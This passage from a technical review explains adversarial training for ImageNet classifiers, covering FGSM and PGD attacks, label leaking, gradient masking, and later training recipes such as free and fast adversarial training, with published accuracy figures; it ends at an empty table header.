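# Adversarial training on ImageNet: recipes for convolutional networks and vision transformers

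## What adversarial training on ImageNet involves and what it costs

Adversarial training teaches a neural network to keep its answer when someone deliberately makes small changes to the input. An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "panda" or "gibbon". It ordinarily learns from unaltered pictures. In adversarial training, a program first alters each training picture to make the current network fail, and the network then learns the correct label for the altered picture. Researchers developed the method mostly on very small images because it multiplies the computation needed for training. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, the computation needed begins to limit which experiments researchers can run.

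### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added an imperceptible pattern to a photograph of a panda, and GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled the result a gibbon.

Goodfellow and colleagues start their explanation with a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose an attacker shifts each of n inputs by a small amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. The sum then grows by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight, so the effect increases with the number of inputs even though each input moves by only ε. A colour image of 224×224 pixels has 150,528 values, three per pixel, so with an average weight of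 0.01 and a shift of 4/255 the sum moves by about 24. Random noise of the same size has almost no effect, because its contributions mostly cancel. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same method to work, and the results of their attack supported this.

A threat model defines the slight changes an attacker may make. Here it consists of a norm, which is a way of measuring the total change, and a radius ε, which is the largest total allowed. Three norms are common on ImageNet, and *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) and *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues) both test models at the radii below. Pixel values run from 0 to 1. The last two columns are calculated from the definitions.

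| Norm | What it measures | Usual radius | Change per value if spread evenly over a 224×224 image | Values an attacker could swing all the way from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | the largest single change | 4/255 | 4/255 | none |
| ℓ2 | the square root of the sum of squared changes | 2 | about 1.3/255 | 4 |
| ℓ1 | the sum of the absolute changes | 75 | about 0.13/255 | 75 |

Nearly all adversarial training on ImageNet uses the ℓ∞ norm, which allows a small change to every pixel. The ℓ1 norm instead allows large changes to a few pixels.

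Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 lets each value change by at most 4. For example, changing the values 120, 37 and 254 by +4, −4 and +4 gives 124, 33 and 258. The last is not a legal pixel value, so an attack has to clip it to 255, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out. The largest remaining change is 4, so the altered image is within the radius. Changing even one value by 5 would put the image outside the radius, even if every other value stayed the same.

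### The objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed adversarial training as a single optimisation problem. For a finite training set it reads:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{i}\ \max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\, y_i\big)$$

Here x_i is a training image, y_i is its correct label, f_θ is the network with weights θ, δ is the change to the image, and p specifies the norm. L is the loss, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The survey *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds the condition that x_i + δ must remain a valid image.

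The inner maximisation, which is the attacker's problem, holds the weights fixed and searches for the allowed change δ that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation holds the changes fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, as in ordinary training. Training alternates between the two, batch by batch. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient of the loss at the worst δ can be used to reduce the whole objective, provided the functions are smooth. Real networks are not quite smooth, and no attack reliably finds the exact worst δ, but Mądry and colleagues found that the adversarial loss still fell steadily.

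A small inner maximum would guarantee that no allowed change could fool the network on those images, but an attack only approximates that maximum. It finds some harmful δ, not necessarily the worst one, so the loss it reaches is a lower bound, and a network that does well against the training attack can still fail against a stronger one. Mądry and colleagues found evidence that the gap was small. They restarted their attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs), and the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They left open the possibility of isolated, much worse points that gradient methods miss.

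### FGSM and PGD

Both standard attacks use the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, which shows whether raising or lowering each value increases the loss. Computing this gradient takes one forward pass to get the loss from the image and one backward pass from the loss to the pixels.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step:

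1. Compute the gradient g of the loss at the image x with its correct label y.
2. Set δ = ε · sign(g), so that every value moves by the full ε, up or down.
3. Clip x + δ to the valid pixel range.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes K smaller steps of size α and corrects its position after each:

1. Start from a random δ with every entry between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss at x + δ.
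3. Set δ = δ + α · sign(g).
4. Clip every entry of δ to the interval from −ε to ε, then clip x + δ to the valid pixel range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until K steps are complete.

The first clipping in step 4 is the "projection" in projected gradient descent (PGD). *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) explains that projection for the ℓ∞ norm is just clipping. Projection for other norms is more complicated. PGD-20 means PGD with 20 steps. Adversarial training runs either attack on each image in a batch, computes the loss on the altered images, and updates the weights.

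Random noise is not an adequate substitute for adversarial perturbations in training, although it takes much less computation to generate. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, a network with ordinary training misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples, and networks trained with two kinds of random noise misclassified 86.2% and 90.4%. A similar but larger network trained on FGSM examples misclassified 17.9%.

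### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a specified attack at a specified radius. On CIFAR-10, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, measured 95.0% clean accuracy for an ordinary network and 0.0% robust accuracy under PGD-20 at a radius of 8/255. Adversarial training with seven PGD steps raised robust accuracy to 45.8% but lowered clean accuracy to 87.3%.

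Robust accuracy depends on the attack used to measure it, so the attack should be reported with the figure. Mądry and colleagues tested one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at one radius and measured accuracies of 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20. Results from single-step attacks such as FGSM are therefore a poor guide to robustness. For undefended ImageNet classifiers, the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites FGSM error rates that stay between about 63% and 69% as the radius increases sixteenfold, from 2 to 32 on the 0–255 scale.

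To make results comparable, researchers now mostly report accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Three use the model's gradients, and one only queries its outputs. For ImageNet, researchers usually run AutoAttack on 5,000 validation images selected for RobustBench, a public leaderboard and model collection.

### Datasets and architectures

ImageNet-1K, the version people usually mean by "ImageNet", has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. The photographs vary in size, and training programs usually crop and resize them to 224×224 pixels. Most published advice on adversarial training is based on experiments with CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images of 32×32 pixels in 10 classes.

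Four families of network recur in the ImageNet work:

- **ResNet** is a convolutional network: it slides small filters across the image and shrinks the resulting grid in stages. Shortcut connections add each block's input to its output, which makes deep versions trainable.
- **ViT**, the vision transformer, cuts the image into patches, typically of 16×16 pixels, and updates each patch's representation with a weighted mix of all the others, an operation called self-attention. The number of patches stays the same from the first block to the last.
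- **Swin** is a transformer that starts from smaller patches, typically 4×4 pixels, and restricts self-attention to windows of 7×7 patches. It merges patches between stages, so its grid shrinks as a ResNet's does.
- **ConvNeXt** is a ResNet with a modernised design, partly on the model of Swin. It uses convolutions and no self-attention.

The letter after a model's name gives its size: T for tiny, S for small, B for base and L for large. These labels are not consistent across families. ConvNeXt-T, with 28.6 million weights, is larger than ViT-S, with 22.1 million. Singh and colleagues put both in the same size class, along with the older ResNet-50, which has 25 million. The B models of ViT, Swin and ConvNeXt all have 87 to 89 million.

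### The cost rule

Ordinary training needs one forward and one backward pass per image to update the weights. Each PGD step adds another forward and backward pass through the whole network to compute the gradient with respect to the pixels, so training with K attack steps takes K + 1 forward-backward passes per image. Shafahi and colleagues derive the rule this way, and Wong and colleagues reach the same figure for the one-step case, where an epoch (one round through the training set) of FGSM training takes as much computation as two ordinary epochs. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) attacks only a fraction p of the images, so an epoch over N images takes (pK + 1)N forward-backward passes, which is the same rule when p is 1.

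Measured times are somewhat below the prediction. Shafahi and colleagues needed 780 minutes for ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and 5,418 minutes with seven PGD steps, which is 6.9 times as long, while the rule predicts 8 times. On CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes, training with two steps took 2.5 times as long as ordinary training, against a predicted 3. An attack step can skip computing gradients for the weights, which may explain part of the gap.

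Over a whole run, the cost per training image is the number of epochs times K + 1. This makes it possible to compare runs that divide their budget differently, as in an example from Singh and colleagues:

| Epochs | Attack steps (K) | Passes per image in each epoch | Passes per image over the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 1 | 2 | 150 |
| 50 | 2 | 3 | 150 |
| 37.5 | 3 | 4 | 150 |

On ImageNet, 150 passes per image come to 192 million forward-backward passes. Singh and colleagues' longest run for a small model, 300 epochs with three steps, needed 1,200 passes per image, eight times as many. Runs that use the same compute don't necessarily produce equally robust models, so the best way to divide compute between epochs and steps has to be found by experiment.

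Compute also depends on the size of the network and of the image. Wang and colleagues estimate that a 300-epoch, three-step run of ConvNeXt-B takes 2.4 × 10¹⁰ GFLOPs (billions of arithmetic operations). The rule gives the same figure: 384 million image presentations × 4 passes × 15.4 GFLOPs for one ConvNeXt-B forward pass. The 15.4 GFLOPs exclude the backward pass, so such totals are better for comparing runs than for estimating electricity use. Wang and colleagues also count a 112×112-pixel image as taking a quarter of the compute of a 224×224 one, in proportion to its pixels.

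Shafahi and colleagues note that two early ImageNet projects used 128 and 53 data-centre GPUs. Singh and colleagues used about 20,000 GPU-hours for their study on eight A100 GPUs, which is more than three months of running all eight continuously.

### Why ImageNet is harder than CIFAR-10

Much of the difference comes from the amount of data. An ImageNet image at the usual resolution has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image, and the training set has about 26 times as many images, so one epoch covers roughly 1,250 times as many pixels. A researcher who can test dozens of settings on CIFAR-10 may have enough compute to test only two or three on ImageNet.

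The evidence is mixed on whether more pixels also favour the attacker, who can change every additional value by the full ε under the ℓ∞ norm. Singh and colleagues trained models at 224×224 pixels and found that robust accuracy was highest when they tested at 256 or 288, so up to a point the extra detail helped the classifier more than the attack.

The number of classes is a clearer handicap. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, and some of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are very similar. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 allow a rough comparison because their images are the same size. With the same architecture and seven-step training, Shafahi and colleagues report 45.8% robust accuracy under PGD-20 on CIFAR-10 and 22.8% on CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy also fell, from 87.3% to 59.9%, but proportionally less. CIFAR-100 has only a tenth as many training images per class, so the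 number of classes does not explain the whole drop. The usual perturbation radius is 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, so robust accuracies on the two datasets are not directly comparable.

Adversarial training can also fail outright. Mądry and colleagues found that low-capacity networks that learned well from ordinary images predicted one fixed class for every input when trained against PGD. On ImageNet, networks of normal size can fail too. Singh and colleagues report that when earlier groups combined adversarial training with strong random changes to the training images, one group saw ViTs collapse and another saw ConvNeXt training diverge. Their own attempt to train a ConvNeXt this way from random weights also failed, but the same changes helped when they started from a network that already classified ordinary images well.

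## First attempts on ImageNet, 2016 to 2019

Researchers began adversarial training on ImageNet in 2016, the year before Mądry and colleagues published PGD training on small images. Four successive projects ran through the end of 2018, and Alexey Kurakin and Ian Goodfellow worked on the first three. Each project reported a large gain in robustness that shrank when someone ran a stronger attack.

### Mixed batches and single-step attacks

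Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained Inception v3, a convolutional network, on 50 machines that each processed 32 images at a time. In every batch of 32 they replaced 16 images with adversarial versions and left the other 16 unaltered. The network used batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside it by their average and spread over the current batch, and they found it important for each batch to contain both kinds of image. Their loss was a weighted average:

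$$\text{Loss}=\frac{1}{(m-k)+\lambda k}\Big(\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{clean}}L(x_i,y_i)+\lambda\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{adv}}L(x_i^{\text{adv}},y_i)\Big)$$

Here m is the batch size, k the number of adversarial images and λ the weight of each. With m = 32, k = 16 and λ = 0.3, the adversarial half of the batch carried 4.8 of the 20.8 units of weight, or 23%. The mixture helped clean accuracy. When Kurakin and colleagues replaced all 32 images, clean accuracy fell from 77.6% to 76.3%, while accuracy under a single-step attack at radius 16 rose only from 75.4% to 75.8%. (Radii in this section are on the 0–255 scale.)

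They also drew a new radius for each image, between 0 and 16, with small values more likely than large ones, because a network trained at one fixed radius became robust only at that radius.

Kurakin and colleagues trained with a targeted variant of FGSM. Standard FGSM is untargeted, so any wrong answer counts as a success. Their variant instead moves the image towards one particular wrong class, the one to which the network assigned the lowest probability, by taking a single step of size ε to raise that probability. The multi-step version takes about 20 steps of size 1 at radius 16.

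| Test images | Accuracy after ordinary training | Accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| Single-step attack, radius 4 | 27.2% | 74.0% |
| Single-step attack, radius 16 | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Multi-step attack, radius 4 | 5.5% | 7.5% |
| Multi-step attack, radius 16 | 0.7% | 1.5% |

Kurakin and colleagues reported that robustness to the single-step attack was almost as high as clean accuracy, but that there was almost none against the multi-step attack. They also tried training on multi-step examples, gained no robustness from it, and suggested that much larger networks might be necessary.

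Kurakin and colleagues did see some protection against black-box attackers, who, unlike white-box attackers, cannot see the network's weights. A black-box attacker can build adversarial examples on a different network and hope that they transfer. In tests between ordinary networks at radius 16, 47% to 59% of successful FGSM examples also fooled a second network, but only 9% to 15% of the multi-step targeted examples did. The researchers concluded that the attacks their network could not resist were also the least likely to transfer.

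### Label leaking

Plain FGSM had given a very odd result. After training on FGSM examples, the network classified 76.6% of unaltered images correctly but 88.7% of FGSM images at radius 8. The attack seemed to be helping. Kurakin and colleagues named the effect label leaking and explained it as follows:

1. FGSM computes the gradient of the loss for the correct label, so the pattern it adds to the image depends on that label.
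2. It adds the pattern in a single step of fixed size, which makes the alteration simple and predictable.
3. During training the network sees many such alterations together with the correct labels, and it learns to recognise the alteration as a clue to the label.
4. At test time FGSM again uses the correct label, so it writes the same clue into the test image.

The effect disappeared when they used an attack that did not need the correct label, so they trained on images perturbed toward the class the model rated least likely. It also disappeared with multi-step attacks, presumably because their output is more varied. When they used the least-likely-class attack for both training and testing, accuracy on adversarial images was between 72.0% and 73.4%, below the clean accuracy of 77.3%, as expected. Targeting a random class worked about equally well.

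Another way to avoid using the correct label is to run FGSM with the label the network predicts. Kurakin and colleagues recommended this for testing, but it barely helped as a training method. Accuracy under ordinary FGSM at radius 16 was 40.0%, compared with 36.7% without adversarial training and 72.2% after training on examples that target the least likely class.

Label leaking can also go unnoticed. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined an earlier adversarially trained MNIST classifier and found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images, too few to push adversarial accuracy above clean accuracy.

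### Gradient masking

Removing the leak did not make the network robust to multi-step attacks. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) traced the remaining weakness to gradient masking, in which the gradient at an image no longer leads an attacker to the changes that fool the network, although those changes still exist.

Single-step training lowers the loss only at the one altered image that the attack returns. A network can achieve this by having a low loss everywhere within the radius, which is real robustness. It can also achieve this by having a loss that bends sharply near each image, so that the gradient there doesn't point toward the changes that cause errors. Suppose raising a pixel by 16 would cause an error, but the loss dips slightly over the first unit. FGSM uses only the gradient at the original image, so it lowers the pixel by 16 and misses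 the error. The weights determine both how the network classifies an image and which altered image the attack returns, so training can reduce the loss by weakening the attack.

Tramèr and colleagues compared single-step and multi-step attacks on Kurakin's adversarially trained Inception v3 and on an ordinary one. On the same images, the single-step attack reached 7% of the multi-step attack's loss in the adversarially trained network, compared with 19% in the ordinary one. The two attacks also changed the images in less similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.02 instead of 0.13. The average gradient was larger than in the ordinary network, so the loss had not simply become flat around the images.

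A small change to the attack got around the masking. Tramèr and colleagues first moved each pixel by 8 in a random direction and then took a single gradient step of 8, which kept the total change within 16. Accuracy fell from 73.4% under the usual single-step attack to 35.2%. With two gradient steps of 8 and no random step, accuracy was 41.7%, so a random first step made the attack stronger than a first step along the gradient did.

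Adversarial examples built on other networks were also more effective against Kurakin's network than expected. Single-step examples that Tramèr and colleagues built on an ordinary Inception v4 reduced its accuracy to 63.7%, ten points below its accuracy under the white-box version of the same attack. This contradicted the earlier hope that robustness to single-step attacks would carry over to black-box attackers.

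Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, turned such observations into a list of warning signs. A black-box attack should not do better than a white-box attack, which has access to all the same information and more. A multi-step attack should beat a single-step one, a larger radius should make an attack more successful, and an attack with no limit on the radius should always succeed. Random sampling should not find adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none. When one of these expectations fails, the attack is probably not finding the worst changes. Athalye and colleagues found that seven of the nine defences they examined from a single 2018 conference relied on masked gradients. They broke six completely and one partially.

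The number of attack steps during training has a direct effect on the shape of the loss. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured how far the loss departs from the straight line that its gradient predicts:

$$\gamma(\epsilon,x)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big|L(x+\delta)-L(x)-\delta^{\top}\nabla_xL(x)\big|$$

A γ near zero means the gradient at the image describes the whole allowed region well, so this kind of masking cannot occur. On CIFAR-10, γ was around 10 for networks trained with one or two PGD steps and around 0.1 for those trained with four or more. Later single-step methods are designed to keep γ low without the extra steps.

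### Examples from other networks

Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training as a remedy that needs less computation. For each batch, the method generates single-step examples from a randomly chosen network, either the one in training or one of several that other people have already trained. The weights of these other networks stay fixed, so the new network cannot weaken their attacks. Adversarial examples often transfer between networks, so Tramèr and colleagues expected examples from the fixed networks to approximate the worst case reasonably well.

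They tested the result at radius 16 with several attacks built on three other networks not used in training. The table gives the lowest accuracy under any of these transferred attacks.

| Inception v3 trained on | Clean accuracy | White-box single-step attack | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images only | 78.0% | 30.4% | 48.8% |
| Its own single-step examples | 78.0% | 73.4% | 59.2% |
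| Its own and those of two other networks | 76.4% | 70.0% | 66.0% |
| Its own and those of three other networks | 75.8% | 56.7% | 66.6% |

Adding a third outside network lowered accuracy against the white-box single-step attack by 13 points and barely improved it against transferred attacks. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the benefit came mainly from separating the attack from the network being trained, and less from the variety of examples. The masking also weakened, with the single-step attack now reaching 13% or 18% of the multi-step attack's loss, depending on the number of outside networks.

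Tramèr and colleagues acknowledged that white-box multi-step attacks still succeeded almost every time, and claimed robustness only against black-box attackers. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) reported white-box accuracy of 1.3% for the network from Tramèr and colleagues, compared with 1.5% for the 2016 network.

The black-box claim held for about a year. A larger network trained in this way placed first among 70 entries in the first round of a 2017 competition, with 95.3% accuracy on images chosen to be easy. Kannan and colleagues then generated adversarial examples using a network they had trained against multi-step attacks. These examples transferred much better than those in earlier tests, and accuracy under the worst transferred attack fell from 66.6% to 47.1%.

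### Adversarial logit pairing

Kannan and colleagues were the first to report PGD training on ImageNet. They used 53 P100 GPUs, including three spares, with 1,600 images per batch, and training took about six days. They trained on both clean and adversarial images, as Kurakin and colleagues had done, and the resulting model reached only 3.9% accuracy under their strongest white-box attack at radius 16.

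They then added a term to the loss. A classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, before it converts the scores to probabilities. Adversarial logit pairing penalises the difference between the logits of a clean image x and those of its adversarial version x̃:

$$J(\theta)+\lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}D\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,f_\theta(\tilde{x}_i)\big)$$

J is the ordinary loss on both kinds of image, f_θ gives the logits, D is an ℓ2 loss on the difference between the two images' logits, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. Kannan and colleagues reasoned that standard adversarial training teaches a network that both images show, say, a cat, and that pairing also teaches it that they show the same cat. They reported that accuracy rose from 3.9% to 27.9%.

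Kannan and colleagues used attacks of at most ten steps. For *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) downloaded the group's released ImageNet model and ran the accompanying test program. Raising the number of PGD steps from the default 20 to 100 reduced accuracy substantially. They then wrote their own PGD attack with up to 1,000 steps, which reduced accuracy to almost zero. Plots of the loss around test images showed a bumpier surface than for an ordinary network, which slowed the attack but did not stop it.

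A few months later, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested another released model, which Kannan and colleagues had adapted to Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. They varied the attack's step size and number of steps, and restarted it from up to 100 random points.

| Model with logit pairing | Attack at radius 16 | Accuracy | Tested by |
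|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased, ImageNet | Targeted, up to 10 steps | 27.9% | Kannan and colleagues |
| Released, ImageNet | Targeted, up to 1,000 steps | 0.6% | Engstrom and colleagues |
| Released, ImageNet | Untargeted, up to 1,000 steps | 0.1% | Engstrom and colleagues |
| Released, Tiny ImageNet | Targeted, 10 steps | 31.8% | Mosbach and colleagues |
| Released, Tiny ImageNet | Targeted, 400 steps | 10.0% | Mosbach and colleagues |
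| Released, Tiny ImageNet | Targeted, 400 steps, 100 starts | 3.6% | Mosbach and colleagues |

The first two rows describe different networks. Kannan and colleagues accepted Engstrom's result but told him and his co-authors that the published figures came from other, unreleased models. The 0.6% is therefore not direct evidence that the 27.9% was wrong. Still, there is little reason to trust the original figure, because the original tests stopped at ten steps and both released models lost nearly all their accuracy once the attack ran for more than ten or twenty.

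Mosbach and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on Tiny ImageNet to test whether pairing improves adversarial training. Pairing raised accuracy under their strongest attack from 9.4% to 13.5% when half of each batch was clean. When all the images were adversarial, it raised that accuracy only from 16.3% to 16.5% and reduced clean accuracy from 41.2% to 37.0%. Replacing the clean images with adversarial ones improved robustness more than pairing did.

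### Feature denoising and 30-step PGD

Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, trained only on adversarial images and used far more computation. They ran 30 PGD steps of size 1 for every batch, at radius 16 and with random target classes. The attack started from the clean images in a fifth of the batches and from random points within the radius in the rest. Training ran for 110 epochs on 128 V100 GPUs with 4,096 images per batch. It took 38 hours for a ResNet-101 and 52 hours for a ResNet-152, or about 6,700 GPU-hours for the larger network. With 30 forward-backward passes for the attack and one for the weight update, each training image required 110 × 31 = 3,410 passes, nearly three times as many as in Singh and colleagues' longest run for a small model.

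The architectural idea came from looking at feature maps, the grids of values that a convolutional network computes between its input and its output. For a clean image the high values were mostly on the object. For an adversarial image they were scattered over the background as well, although the change to the pixels was small. Xie and colleagues added blocks to the network to suppress this noise. The best version used non-local means, which replaces the features at each position i with a weighted average over all positions j:

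$$y_i=\frac{1}{C(x)}\sum_{j}w(x_i,x_j)\,x_j$$

The weight w is larger when the features at the two positions are more similar, and C(x) normalises the sum. Isolated noise should mostly average out, while a pattern that recurs across the image should remain. In the variant with exponential weights, w/C is the same weighting as in a transformer's self-attention.

Averaging can also remove useful detail, so the block passes the average through a 1×1 convolution, which recombines the values at each position, and adds the result to the original features. Without the 1×1 convolution, accuracy under 100 PGD steps fell from 45.5% to 36.8%, and without the addition, the network failed to train. Xie and colleagues placed four blocks in a ResNet-152, one at the end of each stage.

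| ResNet-152 after PGD training | Clean accuracy | Targeted PGD, 10 steps | Targeted PGD, 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without denoising blocks | 62.3% | 52.5% | 39.2% |
| With four denoising blocks | 65.3% | 55.7% | 42.6% |

Most of the improvement over earlier work came from the training. The plain ResNet-152 scored 52.5%, against the 27.9% that Kannan and colleagues had claimed under the same ten-step protocol, and the blocks added 3.2 points. The two projects used different networks, so PGD training does not explain the entire gap of almost 25 points. But a plain ResNet-101 reached 49.7%, which suggests that depth accounts for only a small part of the gap.

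A denoising block also adds weights, which could explain the last three points. To check, Xie and colleagues trained one version with "null" blocks, which kept the 1×1 convolution but did no averaging, and another with four ordinary ResNet blocks. Under white-box attacks, every denoising variant was more robust than both, even one that used a simple average over 3×3 positions. The averaging also helped in a separate test with transferred attacks at radius 32, where accuracy was 43.1% for the plain network, 44.1% with null blocks and 46.2% with a non-local version that had the same number of weights as the null version.

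It is less certain whether the blocks helped by removing noise. Xie and colleagues found no good way to measure feature noise across different networks. The blocks also raised the adversarially trained network's clean accuracy by three points, about as much as its robust accuracy, so they may have made the network better at the training task in general. The blocks made no significant difference to a ResNet-152 with ordinary training.

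### Targeted attacks at 16/255 and untargeted attacks at 4/255

Xie's 55.7% is not directly comparable with current results, although it looks competitive. Kannan and Xie both tested against attacks that aim for a randomly chosen class, as Athalye and colleagues had recommended for ImageNet. Some ImageNet classes are so similar that an attack proves little by turning a German shepherd into a Doberman. A randomly chosen class is usually much less similar to the original, so an attack that reaches it is more convincing.

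Using random target classes makes the test easier for a defence. A targeted attack uses all of its permitted perturbation to move the image towards one random class, even when a much smaller change would have made the model label a German shepherd as a Doberman. An untargeted attack can use whichever of the 999 wrong classes is nearest. Athalye and colleagues also noted that it is harder for a defender to show robustness to untargeted attacks.

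Qin and colleagues tested published networks, including the denoising model from Xie and colleagues, with an untargeted attack at the original radius of 16/255. On the first 1,000 test images, accuracy was below 8% for every network. Xie and colleagues had reported 42.6% for the denoising model after 2,000 steps of a targeted attack at the same radius.

Today's usual radius of 4/255 lets each pixel change a quarter as much as the older 16/255, which makes the test easier, but the untargeted attack makes it harder. The size of each effect depends on the network and on how its classes lie relative to one another, so there is no fixed conversion between the old and new figures. The training also differs, since Xie's networks learned from targeted examples at the larger radius. A fair comparison requires running the same attack on both networks at the same radius and on the same images.

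Qin and colleagues trained their own two versions of a ResNet-152 at a radius of 4/255, one with standard adversarial training and one with denoising blocks, and compared them with a network trained to keep γ small. The small-γ network reached 47% accuracy under an untargeted attack, more than seven points above the other two. With 1,000 images, the sampling error on that figure is about three points either way. They used their own set of attacks because AutoAttack did not yet exist, but researchers still use the same norm, radius and untargeted goal.

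## Choosing the attack used during training

Most recent adversarial training on ImageNet uses an untargeted attack at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255. Practitioners still have to decide how thoroughly to search within that radius. Each extra attack step adds a forward-backward pass per image, so this choice largely determines how much compute training takes.

### The settings

Current ImageNet recipes use one to three attack steps. K steps of size α can change a pixel value by at most Kα. When Shafahi and colleagues ran two-step PGD at radius 4/255, they used steps of 2/255, just enough to get from the original value to the edge of the allowed range. Smaller steps would have left the outer part of that range out of reach. Much larger steps push nearly every value to the edge, which is dangerous when the attack takes only one step.

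The trainer also chooses whether the attack starts at the unaltered image or at a random point within the radius, and whether to use PGD or APGD. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts the step size automatically, so it needs no retuning when the radius or the number of steps changes.

Some recipes also warm up the radius, which means that training begins with a small ε and raises it to the full value. Singh and colleagues list this as one element of a recipe by Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal for XCiT, a transformer with some convolutional elements. There is little evidence that the warm-up itself helps. Singh and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt-T at a fixed radius and reached 46.5% robust accuracy with 150 passes per image, while the ConvNeXt-T from Debenedetti's group reached 44.4% with 220. The two recipes also differ in starting weights and augmentation, so the comparison shows only that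 a good result doesn't require warm-up. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Ignition Phase*, tested training with gradually stronger attacks against ordinary PGD training and found that it often raised clean accuracy but did not consistently raise robust accuracy. (The largest ImageNet runs strengthen the attack late in training for a different reason, to save compute.)

### Free adversarial training

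In PGD training, the program runs one set of passes to alter the image and another pass to update the weights. Shafahi and colleagues noticed that a single backward pass can supply both gradients. Their "free" adversarial training works as follows:

1. Take a batch of images and add the change δ left over from the previous batch (zero at the very beginning).
2. Run one forward and one backward pass, and compute the gradients for the weights and for the pixels together.
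3. Update the weights.
4. Move δ by ε in the direction of the sign of the pixel gradient, and clip it to the radius.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the batch has had m turns, then go on to the next batch.

Dividing the number of epochs by m keeps the total work constant, so a run with m = 4 and a nominal 92 epochs goes through the training set only 23 times. The attack is also slightly out of date, because each δ is computed for the weights from before the latest update.

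Shafahi and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at radius 2/255 and tested it with PGD-100. Robust accuracy was 36.3% with m = 2 repetitions, 43.4% with m = 4 and 40.0% with m = 8. Clean accuracy fell from 71.2% to 64.4% to 58.1%, so there was no reason to go beyond four repetitions.

At radius 4/255, free training with m = 4 gave 60.2% clean and 31.8% robust accuracy after about 50 hours on four P100 GPUs. Two-step PGD gave 64.1% and 36.3% but took 174 hours, which is 3.46 times as long and somewhat more than the factor of three predicted by the cost rule. Free training reached similar accuracy with a larger network, a ResNet-152, which gave 64.4% and 36.0% in about 2.4 times the ResNet-50's free training time. Free training was thus a reasonable choice when training compute was limited, provided that the user had enough compute to run the larger network afterwards. *Defense That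 Attacks* (2025) still uses it for its adversarially trained models.

### Fast adversarial training

Free training takes full-size FGSM steps, yet it produced robustness to PGD where plain FGSM training had failed. Wong and colleagues suspected that this was because the leftover δ started the attack somewhere other than the original image. They replaced it with random noise between −ε and ε, which turns the method into PGD training with a single, unusually large step. They tried several versions on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255 and tested them using PGD-50 with ten restarts.

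| Starting point of the attack | Step size | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 8/255 | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| Previous batch's δ | 8/255 | 86.0% | 42.4% |
| Random | 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% |

Both failed versions train the network only on changes of exactly +ε or −ε, except where the gradient is zero. This is because a step of ε from the original image lands on the edge of the allowed region, and a step of 2ε reaches the edge from any starting point. Tramèr's earlier combination of a half-radius random move and a half-radius gradient step is not much better, since every value ends at 0 or ±ε. Wong and colleagues concluded that the training examples need to span the whole allowed region. With their preferred step of 1.25ε, about five values in eight end at the edge, and the rest are spread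 between ε/4 and ε in magnitude.

Wong and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 15 epochs using four RTX 2080 Ti GPUs, and ran free training on their own machines for comparison.

| Training | Radius | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-50, 10 restarts) | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
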